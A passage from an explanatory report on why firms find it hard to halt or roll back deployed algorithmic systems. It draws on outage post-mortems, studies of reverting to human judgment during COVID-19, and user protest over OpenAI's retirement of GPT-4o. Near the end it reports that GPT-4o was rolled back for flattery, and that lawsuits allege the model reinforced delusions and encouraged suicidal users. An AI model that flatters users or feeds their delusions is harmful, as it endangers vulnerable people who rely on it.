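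Firms can lengthen the period in which a rollback works well by releasing each new model to a small share of users first, as Uber does. Fewer people then adapt to the new model, and it generates less of the training data. In the example of followed accounts, giving ranking to 1% of users for 26 weeks would raise the average *x* across all users to only about 0.007, though the affected users would still take just as long to recover.

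A firm can also save a copy of its training data before each release and label later records with the model version that produced them. Engineers can then retrain a restored model without the records that the newer model produced. The saved copy becomes less useful over time because it lacks new users, products and events, so the firm has to choose between old data and data that the newer model has influenced.

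Keeping a holdout group on the old version provides some up-to-date records of how people behave with it. But as the country test showed, the old version can still learn from users of the new one if both train on shared data. Brennan and colleagues discuss *data diversion*, in which each version trains only on its own users' data. This reduces the problem but leaves each version with less data. If only 1% of users stay on the old version, it may perform badly simply because it has so little data. One remedy is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out.

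Shared data can also distort estimates of what a firm would lose by rolling back. An old version may do well in a test partly because it benefits from the new version's discoveries. After a full rollback those discoveries would stop, and the old version might do worse than it did in the test. If the two versions in Netflix's 60-day test shared training data, the test could have underestimated the loss from going back.

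Some researchers switch every user to the new version for a while and then back, to avoid sharing data between groups. Brennan and colleagues note that these *switchback* tests suffer from carryover, meaning that one period's effects continue into the next. A firm that rolls back its whole system should likewise expect the newer version's effects to continue after the old one is restored.

Even a holdout that trains only on its own data cannot preserve the old supply of content, because creators make videos for the ranker that most of their audience uses, and users in the holdout see those videos too. Brennan and colleagues also consider dividing the content, so that each group sees only its own share. That gives the old version separate videos, but the same creators may still be making them with the new ranker in mind. Keeping a whole country on the old version would probably protect more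 of the old behaviour, especially where most people watch local creators.

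## How connected systems make stopping harder

A restored model may fail even with the same users and data as before, because the software around it has changed. Some programs prepare the inputs to ranking and prediction models, and others act on the outputs. The argument that firms have the power to stop but cannot use it relies on these connections. Its second premise is that other systems depend on the one the firm wants to switch off.

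### Dependence that nobody planned

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), then at Google, describe how such connections build up. They borrow the term "technical debt" from software engineering, where it means the future work a team creates by taking shortcuts now.

A model learns from all its inputs together, so changing one input can alter how much weight the model gives to the others. Sculley and colleagues call this *entanglement*, or "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a lender finds that its model treats some ethnic groups unfairly because it uses applicants' postcodes. If engineers remove postcodes and retrain the model, it may give more weight to another input correlated with postcode, such as the branch where each person applied. Engineers can remove an input in minutes, but they then have to test the whole model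 again to find out how its behaviour has changed.

Models can also depend on each other's mistakes. Suppose one model underestimates delivery times by ten minutes, and another team trains a second model that learns to add ten minutes. If engineers then make the first model accurate, customers receive estimates ten minutes too long. A rollback can cause the reverse problem by bringing back errors that newer models no longer correct. When teams stack several of these corrections, improving any single model can make the final result worse.

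Connections that a model's owners don't know about affect a halt most directly. A team might save its predictions in a shared log, and another team might start using them. For example, the software that sends phone notifications could use a feed's estimates of which posts a user will comment on. Sculley and colleagues call such software an *undeclared consumer*. If the feed team halts its ranker, the notifications may stop, or continue with estimates that are days old. Firms can prevent this by restricting who can read a model's output. Sculley and colleagues explain how these hidden dependencies arise but don't measure how common they are.

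### When a better version breaks something

A new version of an algorithm can be more accurate overall and still make mistakes that the old one didn't. *An Empirical Analysis of Backward Compatibility in Machine Learning Systems* (Srivastava, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a finance department that uses software to read receipts. The department keeps a list of fake company names, such as "G00gle llc.", which has zeros in place of the letter o. Engineers then update the software with a larger set of handwriting, and its overall accuracy improves. But it now reads "G00gle llc." as "Google llc.", which isn't on the list, so the fraudulent receipt gets through.

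Srivastava and colleagues propose two scores for detecting this problem. In a made-up test of 1,000 receipts, the old reader gets 900 right and the new one gets 930 right, including 855 of the 900 that the old one got right.

- **Backward trust compatibility** is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version also gets right. Here it is 855 / 900, or 95%.
- **Backward error compatibility** is the share of the new version's errors that the old version also made. The new reader makes 70 errors, and the old one made 25 of them, so the score is 36%.

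The new reader makes 30 fewer errors in total, but 45 of its errors are new, and the department's other software has no safeguards against them.

A rollback also changes the version, so it carries the same risk. If the finance department has rewritten its list to suit the new reader, restoring the old reader may let different fakes through. Engineers can estimate the damage beforehand by running both versions on the same recent receipts.

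Retraining is a poor substitute for a saved copy, because a firm that has deleted its old model but kept the training data may be unable to recreate exactly what it had. Srivastava and colleagues trained 25 pairs of simple credit-risk models on identical data, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. Both models in a pair were right about 70.5% of the time on average, but the second got 5.5% of the first one's correct answers wrong, or roughly 75 new errors in a test of 1,973 cases.

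### When an old version cannot run

A model needs inputs in the same format as its training data. Sculley and colleagues imagine a shop that moves to new product numbers but leaves the old ones in its database to ease the transition. The shop's model keeps using the old numbers for some products. A year later, somebody deletes the code that supplies them, and the model starts to fail. Restoring an earlier copy of the model wouldn't help, because that copy needs the old numbers too.

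One solution is to keep a frozen copy of each input for the older model. This costs money, and the copy gradually goes out of date.

Software given the wrong kind of file may stop, or may keep running and give wrong answers. Both happened on 18 November 2025 at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Cloudflare uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each visitor is to be a bot. The model needs a file listing the features it uses, normally about 60. After a database change, the file contained duplicates and exceeded the software's limit of 200 features, according to Prince's (2025) post-mortem, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*.

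Cloudflare was moving customers to a new version of its traffic-handling software at the time. The new version crashed when it read the file, so visitors to the affected websites saw error pages. The old version kept running but gave every visitor a score of zero, the score an obvious bot would get, so websites that blocked bots turned real people away.

### When the stop control fails

A kill switch is also software. It works only if the network is running, staff can reach the switch, and other programs can handle the change when it takes effect. The table compares the November outage with three others. The times run from the start of each outage.

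| Outage | Trigger | Engineers stopped the fault after | Service returned after | What delayed recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, October 2021 | A maintenance command disconnected the data centres | Several hours | More than seven hours | Engineers lost remote access and internal tools |
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | A policy with blank fields crashed the software that checks requests | 40 minutes | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Restarting programs overloaded a database |
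| Cloudflare, November 2025 | An oversized file for the bot model | 3 hours 4 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes for most traffic, 5 hours 46 minutes for everything | Engineers suspected an attack, and logins later piled up |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | A kill switch exposed an old bug | 24 minutes | 25 minutes | Security controls slowed access to tools |

All four were accidents. A firm planning a halt would probably do better, because it could choose a quiet hour and have its staff ready. But it would still need the controls that failed in these accidents.

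At Facebook, as Meta was then called, the control for repairing the network depended on that same network. Facebook's *More details about the October 4 outage* (2021) traces the outage to the system that manages the capacity of its backbone, the network connecting its data centres. According to BTW Media's *Meta's six-hour disappearance*, a bug in an audit tool let through a command that was meant to assess that capacity during routine maintenance but disconnected the backbone. Communications of the ACM reports that the servers that tell browsers where to find Facebook were still running, but the rest of the internet could no longer reach them.

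The same failure cut off the engineers' remote access and many of their tools, so they had to go to the data centres. Physical security there slowed them further, according to Facebook's account, which gengwg (2021) reposted in *More details about October 4 outage*. *Facebook outage analysis*, by the network-monitoring company ThousandEyes, found that the service was unavailable worldwide for more than seven hours.

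Cloudflare had a similar problem during an outage in November 2025. Its customers change their settings through a dashboard, and the dashboard's login page uses Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human. The outage disabled Turnstile, so most customers who weren't already logged in couldn't change their settings. Cloudflare also acknowledged in *Code Orange* (2025), the repair plan it published in December, that its security systems kept staff from tools they needed in both of its 2025 outages.

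After the November outage, Cloudflare promised more kill switches. Seventeen days later, engineers took down part of its network by using a kill switch. They were changing their software to protect customers from a newly discovered security flaw, and found that an internal testing tool didn't support the change, so they used the switch to turn off the tool's rules. Cloudflare had used this switch successfully before, but never on a rule that runs other rules (Cloudflare, 2025). The switch skipped the rule as intended, but the next piece of code crashed when it tried to read the rule's results, which didn't exist. Websites that accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors.

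The bug had existed for years. Staff followed the standard procedure for the switch, but neither the procedure nor earlier uses of the switch had covered this kind of rule. A firm can therefore use a kill switch regularly and still leave parts of it untested.

Google managed to switch off new code during an outage in 2025, but restarting the software proved harder. On 29 May, Google had added the code to the software that checks whether each request to its cloud services is within the customer's limits. It included a control to turn the code off, which Google calls a red button. On 12 June, a policy with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed the software worldwide. According to Google's incident report, reproduced by its customer Ventrata in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), engineers found the cause within ten minutes and had pressed the red button everywhere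 within forty.

In the largest regions, so many copies of the software then restarted at once that they overloaded the database they all needed. Google calls this a "herd effect". If 10,000 programs restart together and each sends one request to a database that can answer 500 a second, the database needs 20 seconds to answer them all. But if each request times out after five seconds and the program sends another, 7,500 programs will send a second request while the first is still in the queue. The database then wastes time on requests that have already timed out, and the queue may never clear. If engineers start only 400 programs a second, no queue forms and all of them are running after 25 seconds.

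Google's software lacked a standard protection that makes each program wait a random and increasingly long time before it tries again, so engineers had to limit the restarts by hand and send some requests to other databases. Restarting was also risky for Facebook after its 2021 outage. Individual data centres were using tens of megawatts less power than usual, and a sudden return to normal could have damaged electrical systems and caused new crashes.

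A slow recovery also raises the level of harm needed to justify a halt. For the earlier hypothetical firm that earns $10 million an hour and bears all the harm, a one-hour full halt is worthwhile if the harm exceeds $40 million an hour. If the firm then earns only half its usual revenue for four hours while it recovers, it loses another $20 million, and the threshold rises to about $107 million an hour. For a ten-hour halt, the same slow recovery raises the threshold only from $34 million to about $41 million an hour. Like restart costs, slow recovery mainly discourages short halts, such as a pause while engineers find out whether an alarm is real.

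### Do the known remedies work?

Engineers can reasonably reply that all these failures are defects with known remedies. A firm can give its emergency controls a separate network and login, practise using them, and restart services gradually. It can also design software to keep working when a component fails. Cloudflare's customers didn't need bot scores for their websites to load, and the company later concluded that its software should have let visitors through when the scoring failed. The websites went down because of how Cloudflare had connected the model, and it could change that connection and still keep the model.

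Practising shutdowns has helped, within limits. By 2016, Facebook was running "storm" drills in which it shut down whole data centres. Its engineers told SiliconANGLE (2016) that they found surprises all the time and that restarting a data centre took much longer than shutting it down. Facebook credited the drills with preparing it for the surge of traffic at the end of the 2021 outage, though its engineers still had to go to the data centres in person. In 2026, the company added drills that cut power without notice, because its established methods worked best with hours of warning, as Meta's *Lights out systems on* (2026) explains.

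Cloudflare has adopted the remedies most publicly. By May 2026, it had created backup access to 18 important services and practised using it with more than 200 staff. Most configuration changes now spread gradually and reverse automatically if errors rise. If the bot model's file is unreadable, the software is meant to use the previous file or, if that fails, let traffic through. Cloudflare's closing report on *Code Orange* concludes that this work would have prevented both of its 2025 outages. This is plausible because the remedies closely match the faults, but the report contains no measurements of how quickly the company now recovers.

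Gradual release slows down kill switches. Cloudflare's old system could turn off a harmful rule everywhere within seconds, but the same speed allowed it to spread a mistake across the whole network. A switch that takes effect in stages is less likely to crash the whole network, but it leaves the harmful rule running longer on the servers it reaches last. Firms may need a fast switch for severe harm and a gradual one for everything else, and would have to test both.

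The repair work has also caused an outage. On 20 February 2026, Cloudflare released an automated task to replace a risky manual process for removing customers' internet addresses. A bug made the task treat every address block in one of Cloudflare's services as due for deletion. Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, report that the task withdrew about 1,100 blocks, a quarter of the total, before an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Staff had time to save the rest because the task worked through the blocks one after another.

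Stopping the task didn't bring the blocks back. Some customers could restore theirs from the dashboard, but the task had also deleted the settings for about 300 blocks, and Cloudflare had to resend those settings to every machine on its network. It finished more than four hours after the task stopped. The planned system for returning to a saved state wasn't ready, so engineers had to work out the harder repairs as they went. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) treats this ability to adapt as the essence of resilience. The ability is hard to guarantee because it depends on having people who understand the system well enough to improvise.

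An outage at Google in October 2026 shows how a backup can fail together with the system it protects. A cable fault cut the power to a data centre in Britain, and the emergency generators didn't start. Staff had disconnected one of the two supply lines for repairs after a routine test, but the generator controller still detected voltage on it and registered a healthy supply. The standby controller used the same logic and sensors, so it made the same error. The fault also blocked an attempt to switch the power supply remotely.

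Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers' work then moved automatically to neighbouring data centres and overloaded them. One data-processing service sent new batch jobs elsewhere within about a minute, while some databases did not switch for up to 95 minutes because the failure notices arrived late. This suggests that good preparation speeds up recovery, though the services also differ in how much stored data they must protect.

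The main disruption lasted 6 hours and 8 minutes, far longer than the one in June 2025. Comparing the two is little help in judging whether Google's engineering has improved, because a power loss is a different problem from a software crash. Some of the delay was deliberate. Power returned to the data halls after about 80 minutes, but many storage devices had shut down abruptly, so engineers held services back while the devices recovered, to avoid losing customers' data. They then let traffic return gradually.

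## Falling back on human judgment

If a system and its backup both fail, a firm can still hand the decisions to people, provided it has enough staff who still know how to do the work. The COVID-19 pandemic is the best test of this so far, because it made models in many industries wrong at about the same time.

### Why so many models failed together

Predictive models learn from past behaviour, and in early 2020 behaviour changed within weeks. At the end of February, products related to COVID-19 filled the top ten Amazon searches in several countries in less than a week, according to the Benton Institute's *Our weird behavior during the pandemic is messing with AI models*.

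Such a shock can cause a model to make errors in two ways. In *data drift*, the model receives inputs that were rare or absent in its training data, such as thousands of orders for hand sanitiser. In *concept drift*, familiar inputs start to mean something else. For example, a bank customer who suddenly stopped spending on restaurants and travel in 2019 might have lost a job, but in April 2020 the same pattern usually meant a lockdown.

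Instacart, the American grocery delivery company, uses a model to predict whether a shop will have an item in stock. When shoppers emptied the shelves from mid-March 2020, the model's accuracy, by the company's own measure, fell from 93% to 61%, as Vanian (2020) reported in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*. Instacart kept the model running but retrained it on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June, accuracy had recovered to about 85%. People could hardly have done this job instead, because the model covers hundreds of millions of items.

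Forecasts of the next day's electricity demand became less accurate in both New York and Florida after lockdowns began. New York's forecasts had regained their accuracy by May but Florida's had not, according to *The COVID-19 pandemic's impact on U.S. electricity demand and supply* (2020).

People did take on more of the work at Stitch Fix, an online clothing retailer. Its software recommends clothes to thousands of human stylists, who decide what to send each customer. When sales of leggings and other casual sportswear jumped by 350% in a quarter, the software fell behind and the stylists had to rely more on their own judgment of what customers wanted, according to Pressman (2020), in *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior*. The change was easy because the stylists already made the final decisions. Stitch Fix said the stylists helped it keep up with its customers,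 but gave no figures.

### What banks in Britain did

The Bank of England surveyed banks in August 2020 about how the pandemic had affected their use of machine learning and data science. *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science* (Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew, 2020) reports answers from 17 British banks and nine foreign banks operating in Britain, which together held about 88% of UK bank assets. Around 35% of them, or about nine banks, said the pandemic had made their models perform worse. Yet half said machine learning and data science had become more important to their future operations, and none said less important.

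The survey doesn't show whether banks switched off their failing models. Its questions covered budgets, plans and problems, but not whether staff had overridden a model, adjusted its results by hand or stopped using it. Bholat and colleagues say only that the upheaval required banks to recalibrate their models, including traditional statistical ones. The answers also don't show how much worse the models became. In a later summary, *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021), the Bank of England called for more continuous monitoring of models, which suggests that it expected banks to keep using them.

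Banks had reason to want more automation, because customers were flooding them with enquiries and businesses made more than 1.6 million applications to the government's Bounce Back Loan Scheme between March and October. Some banks used machine learning to process government-guaranteed loans. Neither models nor staff could predict who would repay, but under the Bounce Back scheme banks didn't have to judge this, because the government guaranteed the whole loan and so moved the risk to taxpayers.

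### Online lenders that stopped

Early in the pandemic, many American online lenders stopped offering loans through one platform. *Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) uses daily records from this platform, which connects small businesses with lenders whose models rely on hard data such as credit scores and bank statements. In March 2020, applications more than doubled at their peak and the applicants' credit quality improved. The lenders barely changed their terms for businesses that were more exposed to the pandemic, which suggests they were still using their old models. Then many lenders left the platform, and loan offers fell to less than a tenth of their peak.

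*Online Lenders Struggling as the Economic Crisis Deepens* (Donato, 2020) reports that by mid-May, Square and Kabbage had stopped lending completely and OnDeck had paused most of its lending. Lending was the main business of Kabbage and OnDeck, so they clearly could stop all or most of a system they relied on for revenue. Much of the harm fell on small businesses, which lost access to credit when they most needed it.

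Traditional banks kept lending, and Ben-David and colleagues attribute this partly to human knowledge. A loan officer who has known a restaurant owner for ten years can judge whether the restaurant will survive a closure using knowledge that a credit score doesn't capture. But an earlier version of the study, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?*, put more weight on funding. The online lenders could no longer fund new loans, so they might have had to stop lending even with perfect models or many loan officers. The episode is therefore only weak evidence that human judgment was better.

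### YouTube loses its reviewers and brings them back

YouTube normally uses machine learning to find videos that may break its rules, then sends many of them to human reviewers, whose decisions also help train the software. In March 2020, it sent many reviewers home because of the pandemic. It could then either remove only the videos that the remaining reviewers had time to check or let the software remove more videos without review. In *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020), YouTube explains that it chose the second option, knowing that the software would remove some videos that didn't break its rules.

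YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June, roughly double the previous quarter's total, which was 5.6 million according to TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* or 6.1 million according to Tubefilter. Removals more than tripled in violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube accepted the most mistakes.

Creators appealed against about 320,000 removals and won half the time, according to a summary by YouGov. Both the number of appeals and the success rate had doubled since the previous quarter, so YouTube reinstated about four times as many videos while removing only twice as many. The 160,000 or so reinstated videos were 1.4% of all removals, but the true error rate was probably higher, because few creators appealed. To limit the harm to creators, YouTube mostly avoided issuing strikes, its formal penalties, for videos that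 no person had reviewed.

In September, Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, said the company was bringing back more human reviewers. He thought they were better at nuanced decisions about hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. YouTube could do this after six months because it still had the workforce, which it had previously put at about 10,000 people. A firm that had dismissed its reviewers in March would have had to recruit and train new ones.

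Even at full strength, the reviewers could only partly replace the software. Software found 95% of the videos that YouTube removed at first detection that spring, according to Axios' *YouTube removed 11 million videos last quarter using more automation* (2020). Reviewers can correct many of the software's decisions about flagged videos, but they couldn't watch every upload to find the ones worth flagging.

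### Did people do better than the models?

A study of a European online grocer gives the most direct comparison for 2020. Wang, Sanchez Rodrigues and colleagues, in *Algorithm aversion during disruptions*, examined how managers at one distribution centre ordered stock. The company's software recommended an amount for each product:

order = forecast demand until delivery + safety stock − stock held or already on order

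Safety stock is a reserve in case the forecast is too low, and the software raises it when recent forecasts have been less accurate. Suppose the forecast is 100 crates, the centre has 60 in stock or on order, and the typical forecast error (one standard deviation) is 20 crates. To have enough stock 95% of the time, the centre needs about 33 crates in reserve, so it orders 73. If the typical error doubles to 40, the reserve rises to 66 and the order to 106.

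Managers could override the recommended safety stock, and during the pandemic they often raised it. Wang and colleagues simulated what would have happened to 28 products if the managers had followed the software. Availability, the share of days on which a product did not run out, would have been 10.6% higher, or 16.2% higher with a method that adapts faster to recent errors. These results imply availability of about 84% with the managers' changes, 93% with the existing software and 98% with the faster-adapting method. The managers also held more stock on average than they would have with the existing software, so they probably added it to the wrong products or at the wrong times.

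The simulation may overstate how well the software performs, because it treated recorded sales as demand. A shop that has run out of flour records no sales of flour, however many people want it, so the software's task was easier in the simulation than it would have been in reality. Wang and colleagues also had to infer which formula the company used, and they studied a single distribution centre.

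Their explanation for the managers' behaviour is more widely relevant. During a crisis, staff fall ill or are busy with emergencies, so they have less time to learn whether the software still works, and its developers have less time to explain or improve it. The managers then lose trust in the software and rely on their own judgment when they are too busy to judge well.

Other research on human overrides, not specific to the pandemic, has had mixed results. *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* reports a large field experiment at a chain of spare-parts shops, where letting merchants change the forecasts that fed an ordering algorithm raised profits by 4.92% compared with full automation. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that human adjustments typically helped for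 only just over half of products. *Discretion in Automated Supermarket Replenishment* found that after a product sells out, staff tend to order less of it than the software proposes, apparently because they mistake the low sales from an empty shelf for low demand.

People can also do well when events have no close precedent. Codi, Luk and colleagues (2022) found that pooled human forecasts of the COVID-19 epidemic often beat computational models (*Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures*). But pooling forecasts takes time, so a firm could use it to set a policy for the month, though not to approve each payment.

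Human mistakes can be hard to separate from a model's, as in the case of Zillow, the American property website. Its Zillow Offers business used software to help price homes it bought and resold. On 2 November 2021, Zillow Group (2021) announced that it would close the business because home prices had proved much harder to forecast than it expected. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million, expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million the following quarter, and planned to cut about 25% of its staff.

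People had been involved in the pricing all along. Zillow Offers employed pricing specialists to help resolve disagreements over what homes were worth, according to The Real Deal's *Hubris vs machines vs humans* (2021). Inman's *Zillow raced to catch up with Opendoor in a secret initiative* (2021) reports employees' accounts of Project Ketchup, a campaign to catch up with Zillow's rival by buying more homes at the expense of profit. One employee said Zillow was buying 74% of the homes whose owners asked for an offer, when executives had wanted 50% to 60%. Investors suing Zillow allege, in a document published by the law firm Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check (2026), that the company deliberately added adjustments on top of its algorithm to buy more homes, which made it overpay. If the investors are right, human overrides caused much of the loss that Zillow blamed on forecasting.

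Zillow closed its homes division rather than try to run it on human judgment alone, so we don't know whether that would have worked. The closure does show that a firm can give up a system that brings in most of its revenue. The division brought in $1.2 billion of Zillow's $1.7 billion in revenue that quarter but lost $422 million before tax, while the advertising and listings business made a profit. Closing the division still took several quarters, because Zillow had to complete purchases it had already agreed to and sell the homes it owned.

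### Having enough people

Suppose a firm's software makes a million decisions a day, and a reviewer can make 400, or one every 72 seconds in an eight-hour shift. The firm would need 2,500 reviewers on duty each day to replace the software. If each reviewer worked five days a week and the service ran for seven, the firm would have to employ 3,500. With only 250 on duty, it could make 100,000 decisions a day, a tenth of the total. If it queued the rest, the backlog would grow by 900,000 a day.

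The firm could shrink the service to fit its staff, or leave most decisions to the software and have people check the riskiest. Say that 5% of the decisions are wrong, which makes 50,000 errors a day:

| Which tenth the reviewers check | Errors among those decisions | Errors corrected if reviewers catch 80% | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random tenth | 5,000 | 4,000 | 46,000 |
| The riskiest tenth, containing half the errors | 25,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |

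Choosing carefully which decisions to review makes the same staff five times as useful. But the firm needs a way to find the riskiest decisions, and in a shock like the pandemic the model's own estimates of risk may be wrong too. A simple rule, such as sending every loan above a certain size to a person, would find fewer errors in normal times but might be more reliable in a crisis.

Human review was much more feasible for YouTube, which removed about 125,000 videos a day in the spring of 2020. At that rate, 10,000 reviewers could have checked every removal by looking at about a dozen videos each per day, although they also had to check millions of flagged videos that broke no rules. People can't rank a feed like LinkedIn's themselves, because nobody could sort hundreds of posts in a fraction of a second each time a member opens the app. They can set the rules for such a feed or remove particular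 posts, but the practical fallback is a simpler algorithm.

### Keeping the skill

Reviewers who keep their jobs may still get worse at working without the algorithm. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) looked at doctors in four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In colonoscopies done without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the fall. But the doctors were experienced, and the comparison covered only the three months before and the three months after the change.

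In the capacity example, if a similar loss made reviewers a fifth worse at spotting errors, the 250 on duty would correct 16,000 errors a day among the riskiest decisions, down from 20,000. They could probably recover with practice, but the theory of hysteresis described earlier allows for a point beyond which practice alone would not be enough.

Some firms have gone back to using people for work they had automated. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In May 2025, its chief executive told Bloomberg that the focus on cost had lowered quality, and that Klarna was recruiting people so that customers could always reach one, though it kept the assistant. In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced 45 customer-service job cuts after introducing a voice bot. It reversed them the next month, admitting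 that it still needed the roles. Unlike Klarna, the bank could keep its existing staff instead of recruiting.

Recruitment becomes a serious limit when the gap is large. If the firm in the capacity example could put another 150 trained reviewers on duty each month, it would need 15 months to fill the 2,250 missing places. By then, a pandemic-sized shock could be over, or the engineers might have retrained the model several times.

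A cheaper precaution is to keep people practising. The firm could send a random 1% of its decisions (10,000 a day) to reviewers who don't see the model's answer. That would occupy 25 of the 250 reviewers on duty, so if they took turns, each would work unaided about one day in ten. The firm could also compare their decisions with the model's to learn, before a crisis, which kinds of decision people make better.

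## When users object to a change or a withdrawal

A firm may have a good fallback, whether software or trained staff, and still hesitate to use it because its users will object. The third premise of the argument that firms cannot switch off the systems they earn from is that users expect those systems to stay. Users can act on that expectation in three ways:

- They can leave, which costs the firm revenue.
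- They can protest, which puts pressure on managers even if nobody leaves.
- They can hold contracts with the firm or build products on its system, which may give the firm a legal duty or a commercial reason to keep it running.

Users who object may leave or protest, among other responses. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) discusses these two as "exit" and "voice", terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit adds directly to the lost revenue in the stopping rule described earlier. The rule leaves out protest, although managers sometimes give in to it within a day.

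### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o, twice

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and began removing GPT-4o and several older models from ChatGPT. Simon Willison noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that OpenAI gave users no notice period. Old conversations reopened in the nearest GPT-5 equivalent. TechBriefly (2025) reports that OpenAI wanted to simplify the choice of models for ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users.

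Many users were furious. Lai studied 1,482 English posts that used the hashtag #keep4o on X between 6 and 14 August. About 13% described relying on GPT-4o for work or other practical tasks, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also mentioned users' rights, compared with 14.9% of the other posts. This suggests that the way OpenAI made the change added to the anger, although the posts came from only 381 accounts and the link is a correlation.

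Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced on 8 August that GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users had it back, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal. OpenAI could restore the model quickly because it had never stopped running it. GPT-4o was still available through the API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to OpenAI's models.

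Bringing GPT-4o back carried a risk for some users. Days before the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI had acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. Altman said that "way under" 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT (Roytburg, 2025, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*), but even 0.1% of its 700 million users would be 700,000 people.

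On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. This time it didn't back down.

| | August 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | 15 days |
| Position of GPT-4o | Default model until that day | An option for paying users, chosen by 0.1% of users each day |
| Replacement | GPT-5, launched the same day | GPT-5.2, with settings for warmth and tone |
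| OpenAI's stated reason | Simpler choice of models | Replacement improved, and most use had moved to it |
| Result | GPT-4o returned within days | GPT-4o stayed retired |

The protest had not faded by the second retirement. Wu collected 61,846 original #keep4o posts from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026, and posting peaked around that retirement. The count may understate the first protest, because the hashtag was new in August and many early complaints appeared on Reddit. Still, OpenAI went ahead with the second retirement despite a large campaign that was much better organised than the first.

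The biggest difference was probably how many people the withdrawal affected. In August, OpenAI withdrew the model most users had been using the day before. By January, nearly all of them had been using its successors for almost six months. OpenAI also said complaints about the first withdrawal had shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, though many of GPT-4o's remaining users found them poor substitutes.

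The 0.1% figure understates demand, because users on the free plan could not choose GPT-4o after August. If, hypothetically, 5% of users paid, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who had the choice. Wu adds that from September 2025 ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model, even for users who had selected GPT-4o. So OpenAI had restored the model but limited its use in some of the conversations people most wanted it for.

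OpenAI may also have had reasons for retiring GPT-4o that it didn't give. Sources' *OpenAI’s 4o Valentine’s breakup* reports that 13 consolidated lawsuits include allegations that the model isolated users, reinforced delusions and, in the worst cases, encouraged people who were suicidal. OpenAI had already rolled back an overly flattering version of the model in April 2025. It didn't mention the lawsuits or any safety concern in its retirement notice.

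Fifteen days is probably not the "plenty of notice" that OpenAI promised, and the #keep4o movement's *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) accused the company of breaking that promise. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could keep using GPT-4o in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, seven weeks longer than everyone else.

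### How many people left?

If users had a veto over withdrawals, OpenAI could not have retired GPT-4o while they were still protesting. A weaker claim is that enough of them would leave to make a withdrawal unaffordable. The monthly loss is roughly

lost revenue = users of the old version × share who leave × monthly revenue per user

Fortune (2026) estimates that 0.1% of users was about 100,000 people, based on 100 million daily users. If all of them had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost $2 million a month. If the 0.1% was of 700 million weekly users instead, the loss would have been $14 million a month. Both figures assume that everybody left, which is unlikely, although some subscribers paid much more than $20.

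In August 2025, the possible loss was far larger. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's weekly users had left, OpenAI would have lost 700,000 people, as many as the higher estimate of those still choosing GPT-4o in January. OpenAI could not know on 8 August how many would leave, and it could bring the model back cheaply, so the reversal made sense even if few would have left.

The number of users who left is unknown. *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) describes the reversal but gives no count. *Sources* describes one user who cancelled a $20 subscription and paid $130 for a plan from Anthropic, a rival AI company. A petition to bring GPT-4o back had about 21,900 signatures a few days after the second retirement, according to Government Technology's *How many people have signed a petition to bring back GPT-4o?*. That is roughly one signature for every 32,000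 weekly users.

A week after the GPT-5 launch, Altman said ChatGPT was reaching a new high of users every day, according to Futurism. But the total can grow even while many users leave. If 200,000 people leave in a week and a million join, the service still sets a record. New users on the free plan also bring in much less revenue than the subscribers they replace.

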